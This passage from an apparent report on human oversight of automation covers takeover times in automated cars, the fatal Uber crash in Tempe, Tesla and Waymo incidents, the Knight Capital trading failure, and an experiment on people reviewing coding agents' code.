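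Keeping people active is the best-supported remedy for the out-of-the-loop problem, but it gives up some of the benefit of automation, since routine performance tends to be better when the machine also selects the action. Whether it works also depends on the activity. Endsley and Kiris's participants benefited from having to choose, whereas the extra typing in Beck and colleagues' experiment mostly gave people a reason not to object.

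### Students and trained operators

Most of the people in the older experiments were students who had learned the task that day. Only three of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used task experts. The trade-off between routine work and recovery didn't seem to depend on expertise, but with so few expert studies, the meta-analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

Related studies of pilots give little reason to think that training solves the problem. Aviation Today describes simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they later said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another study, more experienced pilots were more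 likely to miss events that their automation had missed.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more broadly that experiments like these can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts, so they would rather develop design principles from observations of complex work. If they are right, a τ from a navigation game is a poor guide to a power plant, and perhaps to a pipeline of several agents whose outputs feed into one another.

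A professional reviewing an agent's work might do better or worse than these students. The students' aid failed on 12 of 100 events in about an hour, while a good coder agent might make a serious mistake once a month, so its reviewer has much less reason to keep looking. On the other hand, a professional knows more about the work and has more to lose from a bad decision. The students had also learned the task that morning, so they had little skill to lose, and a short experiment can't show the effects of months without practice.

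In the flight simulator, a gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds, but a pipeline can wait for the programmer. More time alone may not be enough to catch mistakes, though. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged the suggestion correctly, and no longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones. A manager couldn't have used the timings alone to tell good reviews from bad ones.

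## Drivers asked to take over from automated cars

A car on a motorway, unlike a pipeline, keeps moving while its driver works out what is happening. Researchers have therefore timed handoffs from car to driver closely, and crash investigators have reconstructed some that failed.

### Who watches the road

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. Three of them matter here because they give the person different jobs.

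| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds when the software reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The car | The driver, after a request from the car |
| 4 | The car | The car, which can stop safely by itself |

A level 2 driver supervises the car and must notice problems unaided. A level 3 driver may read or watch a film, but must take over from the software when the car requests it. Level 3 therefore depends on the car giving notice and the driver regaining situation awareness quickly.

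### How long drivers take

Most early studies gave drivers a few seconds to react to a hazard. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) instead examined handoffs without an emergency, such as leaving a motorway at a planned exit. In a simulator, 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over.

Drivers at a simulated 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Drivers who were also doing another task took longer, and their times varied more. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) gives a median of 2.5 seconds for urgent takeovers in earlier research. Without time pressure, the medians were 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, at roughly 4.6 to 6 seconds.

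The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advise designers to plan for the whole range of takeover times. A car that allows only the median time would give half its drivers too little time.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

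Some of the studies compared drivers under two conditions, which helps to show what lengthens a takeover:

- Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer if they were using a handheld device.
- They took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, perhaps because they checked the mirrors or adjusted their seat first.
- They were a full second faster the second time they took over.
- A sound or vibration made them about 1.4 seconds faster than a purely visual request, though few studies tested this.

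Age had no consistent effect. Practice helped, so the averages may overstate how well drivers would perform on the road. Many experiments had people take over repeatedly, while a driver with a reliable car may go months without being asked to.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant. It predicts the natural logarithm of the average takeover time, *T*. For an urgent request with a sound, in a level 3 car whose driver is looking at a fixed screen, with no traffic to consider, it gives

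ln(*T*) = 1.062 + 0.285 − 0.213 + 0.098 − 0.466 = 0.766

so *T* is about 2.15 seconds. The five numbers are a starting value and the effects of level 3 automation, the sound, the screen and the urgency. Because the effects add up on a logarithmic scale, each one multiplies the time. Holding a device multiplies it by 1.26, and having to consider other road users multiplies it by 1.20. A driver with both problems would take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds.

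These figures probably make takeovers look easier than they are. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the averages exclude drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results can't establish how much time is safe.

At 70 mph, a car travels 31.3 meters per second, so it covers 85 meters during an average takeover of 2.72 seconds. If the driver then brakes firmly, at 7 meters per second squared, the car needs another 70 meters to stop, for a total of 155 meters. In a takeover of 25.7 seconds, the slow end of Eriksson and Stanton's range, the car would travel about 800 meters before the driver took control.

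### Hands on the wheel and driving well

Takeover time in these studies ends when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, though the driver may still not know what is in the next lane. Eriksson and colleagues distinguish the control level of driving, which includes grasping the wheel and steadying the car, from the tactical level, which includes spotting an obstacle and deciding how to avoid it.

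Their experiment shows that the two don't always go together. In a simulator, 25 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove at 110 km/h toward a much slower vehicle. Twelve seconds before the car would have hit it, the seat vibrated to tell them to take over. A group of faster cars was approaching in the left lane. Drivers sometimes had room to pull out ahead of them and sometimes had to brake and let them pass.

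The researchers compared four displays. The first gave only the vibration, the second also highlighted the slow vehicle, the third marked whether the left lane was free, and the fourth showed an arrow for the correct maneuver. None of the displays significantly changed how fast people first reacted, but people made more correct decisions with the lane markings or the arrow. Such help also risks automation bias, since a driver may follow a wrong arrow into an occupied lane.

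A fast takeover can even be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues point to studies in which drivers with little time to take over responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. By the capacity test, a driver who grabs the wheel in two seconds and swerves into another car hasn't taken control. Similarly, a programmer who opens the payment code within a minute of an alert may not be ready to change it.

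### The last six seconds in Tempe

In 486 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, the car gave some kind of takeover request. People who supervise test cars often have to act without one. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel.

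The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's sensors and cameras. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
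| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle; holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
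| About 1.0 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had streamed a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down toward the console where she had put her phone.

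The software failed to predict Herzberg's path partly because it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her. The designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The operator had complete authority, since touching the steering wheel or a pedal immediately switched the software off, and her action would have had an obvious effect. But the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a third of the fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

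About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, an alert sounded because the software was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection of Herzberg could have stopped in time. An alert at that first detection might therefore have saved her life, if the operator had responded as quickly as before.

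An alert would have been hard to provide, though. At 5.6 seconds, the software had detected an object but hadn't identified any danger, and an alert for every such object would sound constantly. The misclassification triggered no error in the software. The operator's job was to catch this kind of mistake by watching the road.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. So the role was possible to perform, but it left little room for even a brief lapse.

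### How Uber shaped the operator's job

Several company decisions made the car more dependent on the operator's attention:

- Uber's engineers had the software hold off emergency braking for a second because they worried about false alarms. If the permitted braking then couldn't prevent a crash, the car would only slow gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.
- They turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed below 10 mph in the others.
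- About five months before the crash, Uber removed the second operator from each car. This let it run more cars, but the remaining operator had to log unusual events as well as watch the road.
- Supervisors rarely checked the video from the camera facing the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, mostly after someone had reported a possible violation.

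The operator had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Such practice can make people less watchful, because each uneventful trip leads them to expect another. Like Bainbridge, the NTSB concludes that people are bad at monitoring automation for rare failures.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's automatic braking on. It also let its own software brake immediately in an emergency, even if that would only reduce the impact. Some of these changes helped operators do their job. Others made the car less dependent on operators doing it perfectly, which seems the more reliable approach.

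### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB investigates causes and doesn't decide legal blame.

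In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had only limited control over what happened. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both emphasized the operators' mistakes over the systems that had confused them.

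The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. The operator broke a clear rule and could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so it would be odd to say that she bore no responsibility. But she was the only one criminally charged, even though her employer had designed a job that people predictably do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down, and seldom checked whether she was doing the job.

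The same thing could happen at the online shop. If a company makes a programmer approve hundreds of changes by agents each day and one of those changes overcharges customers, her name will be on the approval. She may deserve some of the blame, but firing her would leave the next reviewer with the same impossible workload.

### Tesla and the attentive driver

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are level 2 systems. Their drivers do much the same job as the Tempe operator, but without her training. Tesla's main defense after crashes is that it tells drivers to stay attentive and ready to take over, so a driver who doesn't is responsible.

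The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018 to causes that included driver inattention and overreliance on automation. But it also recommended that manufacturers of driving automation systems find better ways to detect when a driver has stopped paying attention.

Juries have reached different conclusions about Tesla's liability. In 2023 a California jury cleared the company over a fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible, and the driver two-thirds responsible, for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car ran through an intersection. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he had his foot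 on the accelerator and had overridden the system. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The Miami verdict matters for other systems with a human fallback because it held both the inattentive driver and the company responsible. The company's system may have encouraged the driver's inattention.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles also challenged how Tesla described the driver's job. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. It dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's sales license after the company changed its marketing.

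The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating FSD's performance in poor visibility since October 2024. It has linked the problem to nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA requested more evidence on whether FSD may fail to alert drivers in time for them to respond. This question concerns notice, one of the four tests. A warning may be useless if the driver can't see the hazard any better than the cameras can.

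Electrek reported in March 2026 that NHTSA was also investigating 58 incidents in which cars using FSD broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights, and was separately examining how Tesla reports crashes.

Recent deaths have added to the pressure. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash in New Jersey that killed a school board member. A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes in federal records. A system being on doesn't establish that it caused a crash, and redactions in the records make it hard for the public to judge whether it did.

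Tesla also publishes statistics in support of FSD's safety. In a letter, Senator Markey's office objects that Tesla receives no data from some crashes, reportedly including several fatal ones, so its figures may leave out some of the most serious cases.

### Cars that stop if nobody responds

One way to improve the driver's role is to give more warning and keep the car safe if the driver misses it. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, requires both for level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. An amendment later raised the maximum speed it covers from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

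Under the regulation, a handoff goes roughly like this:

1. The car checks throughout the trip that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over.
2. When it approaches its limits, it requests a takeover, and the warning grows stronger within four seconds.
3. If the driver doesn't respond, the car keeps driving for at least ten seconds after the request began.
4. It then turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 meters per second squared.

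A severe fault can force the car to begin stopping sooner. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 meters in ten seconds and needs roughly another 160 to stop at that rate of braking. The system must therefore be able to drive safely for about half a kilometer after it asks the driver to take over. The car's strategy is *H*(10)*A*. Like the office assistant Friday, it acts by itself when the time limit runs out, but its final action is much more cautious.

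Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed more than ten seconds to take over, so a few would find the car already slowing when they took the wheel. That is much better than a car that stops steering, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is still dangerous, and the driver may have to take over in heavy traffic.

The approach has struggled commercially. Honda leased about a hundred level 3 cars in Japan in 2021, Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany in 2022 and BMW followed in 2024. But in early 2026 Mercedes left the feature out of its updated S-Class, and BMW reportedly planned to drop it from the updated 7 Series. Both companies turned to more capable level 2 systems, which give drivers more help in more places but require them to watch the road.

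### Helpers who advise from a distance

Another option is to build a car that nobody inside can take over. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a car without a permanent steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla put into commercial use in Austin in September 2026. The agency is auditing how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards.

Waymo's driverless taxis have steering wheels, but passengers don't drive. When a car's software can't interpret a scene with confidence, it can send a remote helper a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and the helper answers after looking at the camera images. The helper can also suggest a route, but the software continues to steer and brake, and it can reject the suggestion.

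This arrangement gives the helper less authority than a driver but demands much less of her. She doesn't need to regain control of a moving car in three seconds, and a slow connection won't make her steer late. If the car can wait safely, she may have time to study the scene. One person can also help many cars. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 helpers on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one helper for every 43 cars.

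That ratio works only if few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first sent a helper a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that cars waited too long and blocked streets. The helpers had enough skill, but there were too few of them to handle an event that affected the whole fleet.

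Helpers can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus. Its software was uncertain whether the bus's warning signals were active, so it referred the question to a helper. The helper wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

### Road closures and police traffic breaks

Remote helpers, like robot operators, also depend on the software to detect when it needs help. Waymo's recent trouble on freeways suggests how hard that can be.

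On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). In a separate incident, a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

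The order covered Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five affected areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued. The California restriction lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

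A human driver who sees a row of cones or a patrol car weaving across the lanes can usually work out what the workers or police want, even if the road markings indicate otherwise. These situations are rare on any one trip, but a large fleet will encounter them often. They also vary a lot, which may explain why the problem returned after Waymo took corrective steps following similar incidents in May.

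The cars either didn't ask for help before entering the closure or received help that didn't keep them out. If they didn't ask, the helpers failed the notice test through no fault of their own. If they did ask, the helpers may have lacked the time or information to answer well. Stopping to wait for an answer is also riskier on a freeway than on a city street, so a car at freeway speed has to recognize an unusual scene much earlier.

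Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The specialists will have to watch for closures the software might miss, much the same job the operator had in Tempe.

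## Knight Capital's staff and a trading system they could not stop in time

On August 1, 2012, staff at the American stockbroker Knight Capital had far longer to intervene than the operator in Tempe. Their trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes, making nearly 1,500 trades a second, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares so that other investors can trade. It accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The most detailed public account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings. Knight's software followed fixed rules and had no AI agents, but its components worked together much like a pipeline.

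### An update that missed one server

The component that failed, an order router called SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. On August 1, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was starting a program for small investors, and Knight had written new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg.

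The fault built up over several years:

1. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg, which could now no longer tell when to stop.
3. The new code reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A server with the new code would read the flag as a request for the NYSE program, while a server with only the old code would start Power Peg.
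4. Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

### Ninety-seven emails

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., when SMARS received some customers' orders for pre-market trading. By the time the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled."

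An automatic email revealed the defect, so it wasn't strictly silent. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. The wording may even have reassured anyone who knew that Power Peg was obsolete. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay published on Kitchen Soap, the engineer John Allspaw asks whether staff had received such emails before and whether they trusted them. The answers would help explain why nobody acted.

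### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but that information didn't reach SMARS.

Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, report that Knight employees and exchange officials alerted the firm's managers within minutes. They also compared trading volume across all NYSE stocks with the average for the previous seven days. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) gives the time of the exchange's first call.

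| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | The emails begin |
| 9:30 | The market opens; senior staff see unusual positions building up |
| First minute of trading | NYSE volume is 12% above average |
| Third minute | Volume is 116% above average |
| About 9:35 | The exchange phones Knight, the first of several calls |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at six times greater than average |
| About 10:15 | Volume is close to normal again |

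SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy back. Even the first estimate of the loss, $440 million, was more than the firm's revenue for the previous quarter, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Investors rescued Knight with $400 million in return for most of the company.

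### What a ten-minute diagnosis cost

The average loss was $460 million / 45, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a ten-minute diagnosis cost about $102 million.

The rate of loss varied because trading built up gradually, and the final loss also depended on what Knight got for its unwanted shares. The average still helps show when to stop a system before investigating. Suppose that stopping SMARS for ten minutes would have cost $5 million in lost business, compared with an average loss of $102 million over ten minutes of the fault. Stopping would have been worthwhile if the chance of a fault this serious was above about 5%. Knight's staff could hardly have done this calculation at 9:35, since they didn't know how fast they were losing money, but someone could have worked out a rough version the week before.

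### A reasonable repair that spread the fault

Knight's staff tried to find and fix the problem while SMARS kept trading. They looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. In one attempt to fix it, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it.

This is a normal response to a bad update. The trouble had started on the new code's first day, so the new code was the obvious suspect, and going back to the last working version is often quicker than finding the mistake. Allspaw thinks nobody should be surprised that they tried it. But it made the problem worse:

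1. The seven updated servers were working properly. The faulty one was the server without the update.
2. Uninstalling the new code left the old Power Peg code active on all eight.
3. Customers' orders kept arriving with the flag that started Power Peg.
4. The seven healthy servers therefore began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

If SMARS spread these orders evenly, the rollback raised the share that reached faulty code from one in eight to all of them. The SEC didn't say when the rollback happened, so it's unclear how much of the loss the rollback caused.

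The old version was safe only while no orders carried the flag. To roll back safely, staff also had to block the flagged orders or remove the flag. The online shop's programmer could make the same mistake by restoring the old payment code while the checkout page kept sending orders in the new format.

Other firms have made things worse with a repair. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes a trading firm with two runaway algorithms, the second caused by a bug that someone introduced while fixing the first.

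Allspaw warns against treating the SEC's order as a full explanation of the accident. The order identifies the rules Knight broke, but it doesn't explain what staff saw on their screens or why a rollback seemed promising. Staff may have had better reasons for the rollback than anyone outside the firm knows.

### Knight under the four tests

Knight's staff had the authority to change the code on live servers, but they lacked useful notice. Nobody acted on the emails, and by the time people knew something was wrong, the firm was already losing money and they didn't know which component was causing the problem.

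Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, further limited what the staff could do. It showed positions only after trades had happened, raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares went into an account that held positions from several sources, which made their origin hard to trace.

The rollback technically passes the effect test because it changed the outcome, but it made the outcome worse. Staff lacked an action they could safely take before they understood the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

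### Taking over and stopping

Disconnecting SMARS is different from taking over its role, which would have required a person to split up customers' orders and send them to exchanges. SMARS handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, and it worked too fast for anyone to examine each decision before it took effect. It made about 4,000 trades in 2.72 seconds, the average time drivers need to take over a car.

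Stopping the system takes only one decision and doesn't require knowing which of eight servers is faulty, which is why other traders found the delay so strange. One told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have been "an eternity."

But stopping SMARS didn't undo the trades it had already made. Knight still had to get rid of billions of dollars in shares, though people could now do that work without SMARS adding to it. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount.

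Stopping can also be dangerous. Cendrowski (2012), in *Why Knight won't be the only one*, points out that most fast traders can stop trading as soon as they sense trouble, but market makers have to stay in the market unless there is a major error. If a large market maker leaves suddenly, its customers have to trade elsewhere, perhaps at worse prices. A firm is also left exposed if it stops after buying one investment but before selling another to balance the risk.

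Orders already at an exchange can still trade after a firm stops sending new ones. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, UK rules therefore require an effective kill switch that immediately withdraws orders that haven't yet traded.

In October 2012, the SEC held a public discussion of such failures. The speakers agreed that kill switches were a good idea but disagreed on how to build them, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the trade association SIFMA. The SEC's chairman asked whether a "blunter but simpler" switch might be best. The speakers wanted several layers and thresholds, so that nobody would trigger a switch at the wrong moment. A Nasdaq executive quoted in BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012) also warned against treating the switches as simple. Extra layers prevent unnecessary stops, but they also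 give people more to work out in an emergency.

A company can settle much of this beforehand by deciding who may stop the system, what signs justify stopping it, what happens to unfinished work and how to restart. It should also rehearse the procedure. Stopping the coder agent in the gift-card pipeline is nearly always harmless, but stopping a shop's payment system partway through a sale can leave a customer charged for an order that was never recorded.

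### Limits that machines enforce

Even well-rehearsed staff must notice a problem before they can stop a system, so trading firms also use automatic limits. Software checks each order before it leaves the firm and blocks any that would break a limit. The Chicago Fed lists several controls that might have contained Knight's loss, including limits on the number of orders in a given period and on the size of a position or loss.

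Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software enforced it. The account ended up with about $6.65 billion in bought and short-sold shares, an average of roughly $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that pace, it would have passed the limit in about 0.8 seconds, before anyone watching PMON could have reacted. Knight could also have compared the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it, which would have revealed that 212 orders had turned into millions.

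The firm knew how to build such controls. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. SMARS also had a cap on prices, but the cap didn't cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

People still have to choose each automatic limit, but they can take time to study past trading and ask colleagues. A limit set too low will block good orders on a busy day, and one set too high will offer little protection.

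Checks also slow orders down. In the Chicago Fed's interviews, most firms that built their own trading systems used fewer checks for some strategies so they could trade faster. Some brokers relied entirely on exchanges to catch errors, although the exchanges' checks missed some. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms interviewed had had at least one runaway algorithm.

### Trading halts and canceled trades

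Exchanges have their own automatic protections. One, called limit up-limit down, prevents trades in a stock outside a band around its recent price and can pause trading in it. The SEC approved a pilot of this system two months before Knight's failure, but the pilot didn't start until 2013. The NYSE already had circuit breakers that paused trading in volatile stocks, and a source told the Daily Maverick that they had worked normally that day.

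A limit on prices can't reliably stop a firm from buying far too much. The SEC found that in 37 of the 154 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made more than half the trades. In many of the others, Knight could build up a large position without moving the price as much. One exchange told the Chicago Fed's researchers that it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that slowly accumulated shares. Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* describes a more direct option, in which an exchange cuts off a broker whose trading volume passes a set threshold.

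The exchanges believe that limit up-limit down has reduced the harm from sudden price changes and mistaken trades, according to a filing by the LULD Plan, the group that runs it. They have an interest in defending their system, but they also review it each year. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the existing price bands. The SEC has since approved bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges expect to introduce on December 6, 2026.

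Exchanges can also cancel trades afterward, but this helped Knight very little. The NYSE reviewed 140 stocks and canceled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price. Regulators had tightened the rules on cancellation after a market crash in 2010, when market makers held back because they didn't know which trades would stand. Making mistakes easier to undo can therefore discourage other people from trading.

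### What the rules required and what has changed

The SEC already required automatic limits when Knight failed. Its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and took effect in stages during 2011. It requires brokers to have controls designed to block mistaken or duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. With few exceptions, brokers must control these checks directly and exclusively, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

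Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that the firm complied with the rule. In an earlier mistake, in October 2011, a trading desk accidentally used test data to set prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't check whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

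The rule is still in force, but compliance is uneven. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists recurring failures such as unreasonable limits and checks that leave out some types of orders. Some firms also raise a limit during the day without adequate procedures for returning it to normal.

FINRA distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which let an employee review and release it. Soft blocks avoid rejecting every unusual order, but employees may release orders out of habit. FINRA recommends that employees record why they release an order and that a supervisor check those reasons.

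Evidence from Britain is more encouraging. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the British financial regulator, found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it examined, and many of these controls blocked bad orders before they left the firm's systems. But some firms had weak testing or hadn't made clear who was responsible for the controls. The FCA relied on documents and data from the firms and meetings with them, so its review doesn't show how much money the controls have saved.

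FINRA also recommends that firms regularly test whether their hard blocks work. These tests are useful, but they cover only the controls a firm already has. Knight's review had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

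## People reviewing the work of coding agents

Nobody at Knight checked the installation that missed a server, but in a coding pipeline a developer usually reviews an agent's change before it goes live. Reviewer is the role people most often take in these pipelines. The developer can refuse the change and, unlike a driver, has more than a few seconds to decide. But she can only keep control if she notices that something is wrong, and recent experiments suggest that she often won't.

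### Six short tasks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent wrote code straight into the file. Participants could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

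| Agent's code | Automatic checks | How a person could find the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | No problem to find |
| Silent defect | Pass | Read the code closely or test the right case |
| Visible failure | Fail | Read the comment that came with the failed checks |

Each person did three tasks, one of each kind, then saw their results and did three more.

Participants easily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The rate varied greatly from task to task.

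| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the last step | 6 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
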